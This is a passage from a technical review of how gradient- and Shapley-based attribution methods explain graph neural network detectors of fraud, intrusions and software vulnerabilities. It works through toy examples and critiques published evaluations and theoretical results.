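| Account | Grad-CAM, after round one | Grad-CAM, after round two | Contribution of own feature |
|---|---|---|---|
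| A | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.013 |
| B | 0.110 | 0.118 | 0.025 |
| C | 0.127 | 0.120 | 0.330 |
| D | 0.130 | 0.119 | 0.200 |
| E | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.013 |

C and D supply about nine-tenths of the output, but after the second round Grad-CAM scores all five accounts almost equally. Account A gets 0.113 mostly because it sent money to C. The toy model averages heavily, and a trained GNN with many channels will often separate the nodes better. But its final vectors also mix information from different accounts, so an account can still rank high because of whom it dealt with.

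Image heat-maps have a similar problem, but their blur makes it visible. On a graph, Grad-CAM gives every node its own precise-looking score, and nothing in the display shows that the scores describe overlapping regions. An investigator who wants to know whether A itself affects the output has to change A's features or remove A, and check whether the output changes.

Using earlier layers reduces the mixing, because each node has received information from fewer others. Pope and colleagues tested a variant that averages the heat-maps of all layers. Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, used the same variant on graphs of cells in breast tissue to get smooth scores. Smooth scores may be acceptable to a pathologist who looks at clusters of cells, but they are less useful for deciding which account holder to question.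 In Pope and colleagues' tests, the averaged maps for the two classes together covered more than 99 per cent of the nodes, and only 29 to 60 per cent of the highlighted nodes were specific to one class. The choice of layer can also change the ranking. Among the five accounts, C comes first after round two, but D comes first after round one and in the average of both rounds.

### Averaged gradients and single-node predictions

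The three-node example worked well before rectification because every node had the same gradient. When gradients differ between nodes, averaging them loses information. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that this averaging can make Grad-CAM highlight places in an image that the model did not use. HiResCAM instead multiplies each activation by its own gradient and sums the products at each location. The paper proves that, before rectification, the two methods give identical maps at the last convolutional layer of networks that end in mean pooling and a linear read-out. The same algebra applies to GNNs.

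The next table has the same three nodes and read-out weights but changes how the read-out uses the node vectors. The middle column gives gradient times activation, summed over the channels, for nodes 1, 2 and 3.

| What the read-out uses | Gradient × activation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all nodes | 0.4, 0.1, −0.3 | 0.4, 0.1, 0 |
| Largest value in each channel | 1.2, 0, −0.9 | 0.4, 0.1, 0 |
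| Node 2 only | 0, 0.3, 0 | 0.4, 0.1, 0 |

Grad-CAM returns the same heat-map for three different computations. In the second row, node 2 doesn't have the largest value in either channel, so zeroing its vector would leave the output unchanged, but Grad-CAM still gives it a score of 0.1.

The third row shows node classification. The output is node 2's own class score of 0.3, so the last-layer gradient is zero at every other node. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over the graph and applies the average to every node. Node 1 therefore gets four times node 2's score, even if no path connects them. With a linear read-out, the last-layer map is the same whichever node is being explained, because each node's value is its own class score divided by the number of nodes, with negatives set to zero. The map shows which accounts have high fraud scores, but not why a particular account has one.

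The unaveraged product is correct in this case but uninformative, since it assigns everything to node 2. Finding which neighbours mattered requires going back to an earlier layer or to the input features. In the toy model, D contributes 0.40 to account E's value after two rounds, C contributes 0.11 and E itself contributes 0.04. Multiplying each feature by its own gradient recovers these numbers because the model is linear. Grad-CAM, applied to the features with gradients averaged over all five accounts, gives C 0.18, D 0.16, B 0.04, and A and E 0.02 each. It reverses the order of C and D and gives nonzero scores to A and B, which are three steps from E and can't affect its value. Pope and colleagues tested only predictions about whole graphs, so their results don't cover this use.

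Jaume and colleagues also adapted Grad-CAM++, which changes the channel weights to locate objects better in images. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues that the change amounts to counting only positive gradients. In the mean-pooling example, that would set the second channel's weight to zero and raise node 2's score from 0.1 to 0.2, because the evidence against the class would no longer count.

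### Saturation

A gradient measures only how a model's output responds to small changes in its input. Suppose a detector outputs min(1, a + b), where a and b measure suspicious patterns at two different accounts and either pattern is enough for the maximum score. If a = b = 1, the sum is 2, so a small change in a or b does not affect the output and both gradients are zero. Grad-CAM multiplies activations by averages of such gradients, so both accounts get zero and the heat-map is blank, even though the detector's score is the highest possible.

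Removing just one account would also reveal nothing, because the other keeps the output at 1. Shapley values handle this case because they also consider the output when both are absent. Whichever account joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5.

When a final sigmoid, the function that turns a single score into a probability, is close to its maximum, it shrinks all gradients by the same factor, so the ranking of the nodes doesn't change. Selvaraju and colleagues and Pope and colleagues avoid this shrinkage by using the score before the sigmoid. Saturation inside the network is harder to notice because it can wipe out the gradient for one account's evidence and leave another's intact. The map then looks normal but is missing an important account.

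### Integrated gradients and the Aumann–Shapley value

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and two colleagues introduced in 2017, collects gradients along a path instead of at a single point. The path starts at a baseline input $x'$, such as all features at zero, and runs in a straight line to the actual input $x$. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \tau(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\tau$$

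For min(1, a + b), the path raises a and b together from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to each is 1 until both reach 0.5, and 0 after that. The integral is therefore 0.5 for each, the same as the Shapley values. The attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and it corresponds to the efficiency axiom for Shapley values.

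The formula is a case of the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends Shapley's idea to players that can join in part. Suppose each feature's change from the baseline is cut into thousands of equal pieces, and the pieces join in random order. When 30 per cent of the pieces have joined, almost every order will have included about 30 per cent of each feature. The random orders therefore stay close to the straight line, and a feature's average credit approaches the integral.

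Integrated gradients can give different scores from ordinary Shapley values, which are computed with each feature either fully present or fully absent. For an output of $ab^2$ at a = b = 1, with zero as the baseline, the ordinary Shapley values are 0.5 each. Integrated gradients gives a one third and b two thirds, because the output changes faster with b than with a along the path from the baseline to the input. Both methods depend on the choice of baseline.

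The integral for a standard GNN is usually too hard to solve by hand, so software estimates it by averaging gradients at a limited number of points. With points at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the estimate for min(1, a + b) is 0.4 per account, which leaves 0.2 of the output unexplained. More points reduce the error, but each requires another forward and backward pass.

Feng and colleagues remove this error with APEX, a framework that combines the attribution method with a GNN designed for it, PolyGIN. PolyGIN replaces the usual nonlinear step with $z + \theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is learned, and normalisation with simple scaling, so its class score is a polynomial in the node features. Each block can at most double the polynomial's degree, so with $L$ blocks the score has degree at most $2^L$, and its gradient along the path has degree at most $2^L - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a classical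 integration rule, is exact for polynomials up to degree $2m - 1$ with $m$ specially placed points. APEX therefore needs $2^{L-1}$ points.

Two points are enough for $ab^2$. The gradient with respect to $a$ along the path is $\tau^2$, and its average at the points 0.211 and 0.789 is one third, the exact answer. Feng and colleagues needed eight points for their four-block network, compared with the 50 they used for ordinary integrated gradients. The required number doubles with each additional block, so an eight-block network would need 128.

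PolyGIN's accuracy was within one percentage point of a comparable standard GNN on five benchmarks of molecules, text and synthetic graphs, none of which was an anomaly detection task. The guarantee doesn't extend to networks with the common ReLU activation, batch normalisation or attention. It also covers only the integral, so the baseline still has to be chosen, and Feng and colleagues set it to zero.

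APEX sums the attributions of a node's features into a signed score, so it would report evidence like the third node's −0.3. However, it varies only the features and keeps every link in place. If an attacker plants six links among four existing accounts, the links get no score, and any effect they have on the output appears in the scores of the accounts whose features pass through them.

### GRAM: gradients as the anomaly score

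All these methods explain a model's output, typically a class score. A detector trained without anomaly labels has no "anomalous" class, but Grad-CAM works with any differentiable output, so one could take the gradient of the detector's reconstruction error. GRAM, the detector by Yang and colleagues, instead uses the gradients to compute the anomaly score itself.

For the detection of anomalous graphs, Yang and colleagues train a variational autoencoder on normal graphs. This kind of autoencoder compresses its input into a probability distribution and draws a code from it. During testing they keep just the encoder. It computes a vector $h_n$ for each node, and from these a code $z$ for the whole graph, with entries $z_1, \dots, z_I$. GRAM then calculates

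$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial h_n}, \qquad s_n = \sum_{i=1}^{I}\varphi\bigl(\alpha_i^{\top} h_n\bigr), \qquad \text{graph score} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} s_n$$

where $\varphi$ is the nonlinear function that the encoder uses to produce $z$. The first formula is Grad-CAM's averaging step, repeated for each entry of the code. The second applies the nonlinearity to each entry separately and then adds up the results, so one node can score highly for many different reasons.

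Suppose an encoder maps the three nodes from the earlier example to a code with two entries, the sums of the two channels, and $\varphi$ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The gradient for each entry is 1 in its own channel and 0 in the other, so the nodes score 2, 2 and 3, and the graph scores 7. Node 3 had a Grad-CAM score of zero because Grad-CAM measured support for one class, but it ranks first under GRAM, which measures how strongly a node affects the code in any direction.

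A second version locates anomalous nodes in graphs that each come with a target number, such as the maximum throughput of a small wireless network. Yang and colleagues train a GNN on normal networks to predict that number. They then compute the node scores with the same formula, using the prediction in place of the code, with $I = 1$.

GRAM's node scores add up to the graph score, so its explanation is fully consistent with its decision. This doesn't establish that a high score indicates an anomaly. Yang and colleagues reason that a model trained on normal graphs accounts for normal nodes more easily, so anomalous nodes should get markedly different scores. The formula doesn't directly compare a node with the normal graphs, so information about them can enter only through the trained weights.

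GRAM's theoretical analysis leaves those weights out. It compares a seven-node tree, representing a normal graph, with two rings that share a node, representing an anomaly. The expected graph score is 12.65 for the tree and 16.32 for the double ring, where the shared node scores 2.91 and the other nodes about 2.23. But the analysis sets all weight matrices to the identity, so it involves no training. Each node's features are its list of links, so its expected score is a weighted sum of its own number of links and those of the nodes within four steps. The double ring scores higher because it has eight links and the tree has six. If double rings were normal and trees anomalous, the scores would be the same, and the anomalies would score lower. GRAM outperformed most competing detectors in the paper's experiments, but this analysis can't explain why.

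Neighbour mixing also occurs in GRAM, whose encoder for anomalous graphs has four layers. That is enough for every node in both seven-node examples to receive information from every other node.

Yang and colleagues name two limits of their method, GRAM. It assumes that the training graphs are normal, so if an attacker has planted a pattern in them, the encoder learns that pattern as normal. It also has to train on many graphs, so a bank whose accounts form one large network would first have to divide it, for instance into one network per customer.

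## Attributions on fraud, intrusion and software-fault detectors

Researchers can check whether an attribution points to the source of an anomaly by creating the anomaly themselves. Yang and colleagues tested GRAM this way on wireless networks, each with a source, a target and four relays. They trained a three-layer GNN on 160,000 normal networks to predict maximum throughput. In each of 1,000 other networks, they then halved the communication rates between one randomly chosen relay and the other nodes. GRAM's node scores for the throughput prediction identified the degraded relay in 61.6 per cent of these networks, compared with about 25 per cent for random guessing among the four relays.

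GRAM therefore did much better than chance, but it still picked the wrong node in nearly four networks out of ten, even with only four candidates. The task was also easier than most investigations because every test network contained exactly one degraded relay, whereas a bank examining a customer's network doesn't know in advance whether it contains an anomalous node.

Yang and colleagues also compared GRAM's scores with annotated graphs. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen annotated node scores higher than a randomly chosen unannotated one, so random scoring would give 50 per cent. On molecules with annotated NO₂ and NH₂ groups, GRAM reached 86.4 per cent and the best competitor 82.5. GRAM's result had a standard deviation of 9.4 points across runs, so that lead is uncertain. On each of two sets of graphs made from images of handwritten digits, GRAM reached about 84 per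 cent, while the best competitors reached 77 and 69.

The lead on the digits is clearer, but the annotations are a poor guide to anomalies. They mark every node with non-zero pixels, which covers the whole digit rather than the part that makes it unusual. Ranking nodes by brightness alone would get a perfect score. The wireless test is better evidence that GRAM can locate an anomaly, because the correct answer there is the node that Yang and colleagues altered.

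### Explaining a distance from normal

Four of the methods compared with GRAM in the wireless test score nodes by reconstruction error, and they found the degraded relay in only 22 to 24 per cent of the networks. Yang and colleagues don't investigate why. One possible reason is that an unusual node can cause large errors at its neighbours.

Suppose a detector rebuilds each account's value as the average of its neighbours' values. Accounts P, Q and R form a chain, with Q in the middle, and their values are 1, 4 and 1. A typical value is 1, so only Q is unusual. The detector rebuilds P as 4, Q as 1 and R as 4. Each is off by 3, a squared error of 9, so the errors alone don't identify Q as the unusual account.

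An attribution can do better if it explains the total error of 27. The table gives the Shapley values for two ways of treating an absent account, both of which keep the links.

| Account | Own squared error | Shapley value, absent = typical value | Shapley value, absent = zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Q | 9 | 27 | 36 |
| R | 9 | 0 | −4.5 |

Both versions rank Q first. The calculation also works for a single alarm. If the detector flags P, the typical-value version assigns P's whole error to Q, so the investigator should look at Q.

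The baseline matters more when the anomaly is something missing. Suppose normal accounts receive five payments a day and send five, and a detector scores each account by its squared distance from that norm. An account that receives five payments and sends none scores 25. With the norm as the baseline, the missing outgoing payments get an attribution of 25 and the incoming payments get 0, which is the right explanation. With zero as the baseline, the outgoing payments get 0 because they already equal the baseline, and the incoming payments get −25, so the explanation contains no evidence of anything unusual.

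Multiplying each feature by its gradient doesn't help either. The gradient for incoming payments is zero because they are at their normal level, and the account has no outgoing payments, so their gradient is multiplied by zero. Both attributions are zero, although the account is clearly abnormal.

An investigator can find this problem by running the detector on the baseline. An account with no payments in either direction scores 50, twice as much as the account under investigation, so an explanation with this baseline compares that account with a more anomalous one.

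Even when the baseline has a low score, the analyst still has to choose a comparison group. The charity that receives thousands of small payments after an earthquake is unusual compared with the average account, but perhaps not compared with other charities in the same week. If the explainer fills in absent features from all accounts, the number of donors will probably get a high attribution, but it may get almost none if the explainer uses similar charities instead. A report on such an alarm should name the comparison group, since the attributions have no clear meaning without it.

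Explaining a class probability also requires a baseline, but the labels determine what the model learns to distinguish. Something highly unusual can therefore be irrelevant if it is equally rare in both classes.

### Vulnerable lines of code

Software faults show how much this contrast between classes matters. Developers record which lines they change to repair a fault, so an explanation can be compared with a known location. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used such records to test explanations of seven detectors that classify pieces of C and C++ code as vulnerable or safe. The explained output was the probability of "vulnerable".

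Four of the detectors turn the code into a graph, and three process it as a sequence of tokens, such as names and operators. Cheng and colleagues applied Grad-CAM only to the graph detectors, scoring nodes using the final node vectors, and SHAP only to the sequence detectors, scoring tokens. Their results therefore don't show which method is better.

The code came from SARD, a collection of test programs, and from the Fan dataset, which has more than 10,000 vulnerable functions from real projects and their fixes. Cheng and colleagues explained only the vulnerable code that a detector had correctly flagged. An analyst would also have to deal with explanations of false alarms.

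The line that triggers a fault can be different from the lines that are changed to repair it. In one SARD program, a buffer holds 50 characters, and a later line triggers the fault by copying 99 characters from it. The repair leaves that line unchanged and edits earlier lines so that the buffer holds 100 characters. The copying line therefore doesn't help a classifier tell the vulnerable version from the repaired one, but the buffer size does. A programmer would want to see both places.

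Cheng and colleagues measured what share of the nodes or tokens in the labelled lines appeared among the one, three, five or seven that an explainer ranked highest, and compared it with the share found by random selection. On the graph detectors, Grad-CAM was the best of five explainers at finding triggering lines. It covered at most about 80 per cent of them, for the DeepWuKong detector, and did worse on another, Reveal. The other four explainers did worse than random selection in most cases.

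The result for DeepWuKong may be partly due to how it prepares its input. The detector cuts the program into pieces around statements that could trigger a fault, so a triggering line is likely to be central to the graph before any explainer runs. Grad-CAM found the repaired lines much less often on this detector than two of the other explainers.

IVDetect, one of the graph detectors, uses GNNExplainer to point programmers to suspicious statements. On SARD, the nodes GNNExplainer selected had fidelity scores between 74 and 92 per cent, which means they strongly affected IVDetect's output. But they covered only 7 to 64 per cent of the triggering lines and 18 to 66 per cent of the repaired lines, depending on the number of nodes selected.

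SHAP's results on the sequence detectors show the same gap. The next table gives the percentage of tokens in repaired lines that were among SHAP's top seven. The last column gives the highest percentage an explainer could reach with seven tokens, which is below 100 because the repaired lines often have more than seven.

| Data and detector | SHAP | Random | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARD, TokenLSTM | 23 | 11 | 85 |
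| SARD, SySeVR | 24 | 15 | 86 |
| SARD, VulDeePecker | 28 | 18 | 83 |
| Fan, TokenLSTM | 9 | 5 | 30 |
| Fan, SySeVR | 5 | 3 | 28 |
| Fan, VulDeePecker | 5 | 3 | 23 |

SHAP beat random selection every time but never exceeded about a third of the maximum. Still, it found tokens that the detectors relied on. On SARD, altering its top seven tokens lowered the predicted probability by 0.55 to 0.64 on average, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for seven random tokens. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the detector's outputs for inputs similar to the one being explained, found tokens with an even larger effect on all three detectors, but it covered fewer of the repaired lines than SHAP.

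The most likely explanation is that the detectors often rely on something other than the fault. When Cheng and colleagues repaired some of the vulnerable functions by hand, the detectors still flagged many of them. The detectors raised fewer false alarms on the repaired versions that came with the dataset, apparently because they had learned what those repairs look like. An explanation that misses the faulty line may therefore still accurately show what the detector used. Label errors could also lower the scores on the Fan dataset, because earlier research found mistakes in how it traces faults to lines.

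Malware detection has a similar problem. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far et al., 2025) points out that researchers often take their harmless examples from the operating system. A model can then learn to recognise operating-system programs instead of learning what malware does. A correct attribution for such a model would highlight signs of a program's origin, which an analyst could easily mistake for signs of an attack.

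In two examples from Cheng and colleagues, the detector Reveal correctly flagged a faulty function in the network tool tcpdump and another in the download tool curl. The curl fault was an arithmetic error in a single line, fixed by changing "cut" to "cut + 1". None of the five graph explainers highlighted the line that needed changing in either function, and their explanations differed considerably.

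### Suspicious links in a message network

Intrusion and fraud detectors often have to judge a new link in a network that changes over time, so an explanation can include when something happened as well as which nodes were involved. Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026) compared several attribution methods on one such detector, StrGNN, in *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors*. Their data were 59,835 messages among 1,899 users, and they added artificial anomalous links for testing.

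StrGNN takes the neighbourhood of a link in each of five successive snapshots of the network, with the link itself removed. It processes each neighbourhood with a GNN and feeds the five results in order into a recurrent network, which outputs the probability that the link is anomalous. The attributions score each link in these neighbourhoods and each of the five snapshots.

The experimenters know which links they added, but they don't know which surrounding messages should explain an alarm, because a link placed at random has no cause among the earlier messages. The study can therefore measure how strongly a highlighted message affects StrGNN, but not whether the message helps identify a culprit.

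Nekka and colleagues tested three main approaches. The first multiplies each input by its gradient. The second learns a separate mask for every alarm, as GNNExplainer does. The third, their own X-StrGNN, is amortised, meaning it trains one network to produce the masks for all alarms, as PGExplainer does. Each method selected 20 per cent of the neighbourhood links.

| Method | Effect of removing selected links | Effect of removing top snapshot | Stability | Milliseconds per alarm |
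|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.228 | 0.97 | 0.00 | – |
| Gradient × input | 0.336 | 1.84 | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| Separate mask | 0.337 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 178 |
| Amortised | 0.317 | 1.60 | 0.91 | 0.66 |

The second column is the drop in the probability StrGNN assigns to its own prediction, as a share of the drop when all the evidence is removed. The third compares the top-ranked snapshot with a randomly chosen one, so a value near 1 means the method is no better than chance. Stability is the rank correlation between the attributions before and after a small change to the input.

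The selected links had little effect for any method. Removing all the evidence lowered the probability by only 0.326. The links selected by the gradient method accounted for 0.11 of this 0.326, compared with 0.07 for randomly selected links. Much of StrGNN's decision evidently doesn't depend on a few identifiable messages.

The plain gradient did at least as well as the amortised method at finding influential links and snapshots. The amortised method's results also varied a lot across the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.068 for links and 0.364 for snapshots. Nekka and colleagues treat differences below two standard deviations as ties. By that standard, and judging by the spreads alone, the amortised method isn't clearly better than random selection on either measure, whereas the gradient method is. The separate masks found influential links but did worse than chance at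 finding the important snapshot.

The amortised method's advantages are speed and stability. Nekka and colleagues emphasise that it is 268 times faster than learning separate masks, but it is less than three times faster than the gradient method, which could explain all 1,653 test links in about three seconds. Its high stability needs careful interpretation, because the trained network can keep producing similar rankings when the detector changes. When Nekka and colleagues replaced StrGNN's learned weights with random ones, the new attributions still had a correlation of 0.27 with the old ones.

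They also found an error in StrGNN's published code that mixed up the time axis, so a step in the recurrent network no longer matched a particular snapshot. An explainer could have correctly identified the most influential step and still given the investigator the wrong date. They corrected the error before running their tests.

In *Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution*, Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026) used the same message data to explain another detector, AddGraph, which combines a GNN with an attention mechanism over two recent snapshots and a recurrent memory of earlier ones. They explained the anomaly score of a single link. They scored each current link by multiplying its weight by its gradient, so a missing link always gets a score of zero, however much its absence matters. They scored earlier snapshots by the size of the gradient with respect to the stored memory.

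The explanations covered 40 links in each of two runs, including confident detections, weak detections and false alarms. For the true detections, keeping only the highlighted structure reproduced AddGraph's score almost exactly, but for the most confident ones that structure was the whole neighbourhood, so nothing had been left out. Nodes averaged fewer than two links per snapshot, so a list of the top five nodes often included every node in the neighbourhood. The method's results were also identical to those of a plain gradient.

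The timing results are more informative. Changing the memory from the top-ranked earlier snapshot altered the score by 0.127 on average, compared with 0.074 for a random snapshot. For confident detections, the average changes were 0.332 and 0.125. The explanation can therefore help an analyst find a period that influenced the score, although these averages come from a small number of links.

The study also describes three individual alarms. In one, AddGraph gave a link between users 17 and 1199 a score of 0.99. The explanation highlighted both users, whom an analyst would already know from the alarm, and a snapshot four steps before the recent window. The snapshot is new information, but the example doesn't establish that anything suspicious happened then.

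### Behaviour statistics and payment fraud

Attributions can also show what kind of behaviour triggered an alarm. *Statistical Feature Augmentation for Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Graphs* (Schlinge, Schnipper and Atzmueller, 2026) added nine statistics to each interaction's features, such as how active the sender had recently been and how often it had contacted the same receiver. The paper trained seven detectors on data from Reddit, Wikipedia and an online course platform, and used SHAP to measure how much these statistics contributed to the detectors' decisions.

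Schlinge and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a student who usually posts once a day and then sends twenty messages to one person within two minutes. SHAP could attribute most of the alarm to the unusual level of activity, which is easier to understand than a score for an unnamed feature. However, they measured only how importance was divided between the statistics and the original features, and didn't test whether SHAP finds the right user or interaction.

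The statistics often improved detection. On Reddit, they raised the performance of GraphSAGE from 63 to 84 per cent, on a scale where 50 is chance, and accounted for 80 per cent of the SHAP importance. On the course data, the best detector improved from 77 to 85 per cent, but the statistics accounted for only 21 per cent of the importance. In the Reddit example, another network first compressed the statistics and the original features together, so the detector didn't receive the statistics as separate inputs. This makes it harder to say which behaviour was responsible.

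The importance shares could also change a lot when the same detector was retrained. For DyGFormer on Wikipedia, the statistics received 51 per cent of the importance on average, with a standard deviation of 20.5 percentage points over four runs, while detection performance varied by only 2.8 points. Two versions of a detector can therefore perform about equally well even when SHAP attributes their alarms to quite different inputs.

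Some fraud researchers combine explainers to give a fuller account. Dao's undergraduate dissertation, *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2023), uses GNNExplainer to select a subgraph around a transaction and adds Shapley values for node features and missing edges. Unlike GNNExplainer's weights, Shapley values are signed, so they show whether a feature or edge raises or lowers the model's output.

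Dao used synthetic payment data from J.P. Morgan, in which each transaction has a fraud label. The behaviour rules behind the simulation could in principle show exactly which transfers belong to a fraud pattern, but J.P. Morgan doesn't publish them. The labels therefore show whether a transaction is fraudulent, but not whether the highlighted transfers around it are the right ones.

Dao aims to give an analyst enough evidence to write a plain explanation of a fraud case with little effort. Accuracy tests on models can't show whether an explanation achieves this, because an analyst might ignore a correct highlight or trust a wrong one. Yang and colleagues, Schlinge and colleagues, and Nekka and colleagues in both of their studies evaluated their explanations without analysts, so their results don't show whether the explanations lead to better decisions.

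## What the mathematics guarantees

Studies of working detectors show how often particular explainers miss a known fault, but not whether a better explainer could avoid those misses. Mathematical results can partly answer that, because they apply to every method and model that meets their conditions.

### What the axioms settle

Once an analyst has fixed the players and the value function, the axioms determine every score. They guarantee a score of zero for a node that never changes the payoff. A node that the model depends on can also score zero, because it may raise the payoff in some coalitions and lower it in others, so that its average effect is zero.

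The axioms don't determine which value function to use, because Shapley values satisfy them for every value function. None of the axioms refers to the model, the training data or the investigator's question, so the investigator needs other grounds for choosing whether to delete absent accounts or give them average features.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, also question the additivity axiom, noting that game theorists have described it as "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. Additivity suits models that add separate effects, but not models that multiply. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same score whatever its value. For example, with feature values of 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets one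 third.

### Two ways to fill in what is missing

The main objection of Kumar and colleagues concerns the value function. An explainer has to fill in absent features somehow, and they conclude that both of the usual ways to do it can mislead. A conditional value function averages the output over values that fit the features still present. An interventional one chooses substitutes without regard to the present features, as when an explainer fills in zeros or averages.

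Suppose the payoff is 0.9 if both the speed and the dollar amount of a transfer are known, and 0 if either is missing. Each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.45. The bank then adds a column with the same amount in euros. Under a conditional value function, the amount is known from either column, so speed gets 0.60 and the two amount columns get 0.15 each. Speed now looks four times as important as the dollar amount, although neither the detector nor the transfer has changed. This happens even if the detector never reads the euro column.

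An interventional value function gives a score of zero to a column the detector doesn't use, which is probably what most investigators would expect. But if the detector uses both the dollar and euro columns, the explainer will run it on transfers listed as 500 dollars in one column and 90,000 euros in the other. The training data contained no such records, so the detector's output on them is a poor guide to how it treats real transfers, yet that output is used to compute the scores.

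A model's builder can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite 2020 work by Slack and colleagues, who devised models that discriminate illegally on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones that kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations look fair. An investigator who suspects a detector's supplier therefore can't rely on SHAP values alone to clear the detector.

### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

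In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) start from a logical definition of importance. A set of features is sufficient if holding them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Otherwise it is irrelevant.

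The argument that exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones has two premises. The first is that a sound importance score should be zero for irrelevant features and only for those. The second is that the value function averages the model's output over all settings of the absent features, treating each setting as equally likely.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with just two yes-or-no features.

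| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| No | No | −0.5 |

The case to explain has "yes" for both features. Holding the first feature at "yes" guarantees an output of 1, so only the first feature is relevant. The average output is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with the first known, 1.25 with the second known, and 1 with both. The first feature therefore adds 0.25 if it is added first and −0.25 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0. The second feature adds 0.5 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its value is 0.25.

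Larger models can have the same problem. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that it can occur for Boolean functions with any number of variables. The proof shows that such functions exist, but not how often trained detectors behave this way.

Under the averaging rule, the scores in the example correctly divide the difference between this case and the average one. But they would mislead an investigator who wants to know what would have to change to alter the output, because they point to the second feature instead of the first.

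The critics later changed their diagnosis. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) had called the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed, perhaps because some sets of features shouldn't count as coalitions. Létoffé and colleagues instead blame the value function and keep the Shapley formula. One of their alternative value functions gives a coalition a payoff of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. The first feature in the example then scores 1 and the second scores 0. With this value function, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

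The new scores are never negative, so they can't separate evidence for an alarm from evidence against it. They are also harder to compute, because checking a guarantee means considering every setting of the other features. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the calculation is NP-hard even for a class of logical circuits on which ordinary SHAP scores are quick to compute, so it probably has no fast general method. For a GNN, the check would have to cover every combination of states of the other accounts.

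*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) avoids this by checking the guarantee only against a sample of inputs. A coalition of features counts as sufficient unless some sampled input matches the explained input on those features but has a different output. The check is exact for the sample but can be wrong about the model, since the sample may miss a counterexample.

Létoffé and colleagues also tried a change that needs less computation. It keeps the averaging but replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. They tested it on every possible input to six small decision trees, a total of 112 cases. The standard SHAP tool scored an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified version did so in none. The trees came from earlier work on the problem, so 43 in 112 isn't an estimate of how common the error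 is. The modified version also isn't guaranteed to avoid the error in other models.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

An investigator might read a positive score as a sign that more of the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show why this is unsafe. Their theorem has three main premises:

- The attribution method is complete (its scores add up to the output's distance from the baseline) and linear. Linearity means that if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.
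- The model could be any of a wide range of functions, including simple ones made of straight-line pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.
- The baseline includes values outside the small range in which the investigator imagines changing the feature.

Under these conditions, no rule that uses only the attribution is guaranteed to predict how the output responds to the change better than guessing would.

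The next table shows why, using three detectors that score an account by its number of transfers in a day. Each gives a score of 0 for no transfers, and the score follows a straight line between the listed points. The account under investigation made ten transfers, and the baseline is zero.

| Detector | Score at 5 | Score at 10 | Score at 11 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
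| Falling after 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Flat after 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Completeness requires all three attributions to be 0.50, because only one feature can receive the difference. But one more transfer would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the detector. With several features, completeness alone no longer determines each attribution, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any attribution value and any local behaviour, some model in the class still has both.

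Computing an attribution more accurately doesn't make it a reliable guide to how the output will respond to a change in the input. For example, the function $3x - 2x^2$ has an exact attribution of +1 at $x = 1$ with a baseline of zero, but increasing $x$ from there lowers the output. The polynomial network that Feng and colleagues designed for exact integration could compute this function.

The theorem describes the worst case. Any way of reading the attributions fails on some model, but real detectors might rarely resemble that model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments with ten trained networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could show that raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether they could show that the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were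 close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

The theorem assumes features with many possible values, such as amounts, so it doesn't directly cover nodes that are either present or absent. Shapley values are similarly ambiguous for such nodes, however. In the earlier three-account example, the two detectors had identical Shapley values, but removing one account affected their outputs differently.

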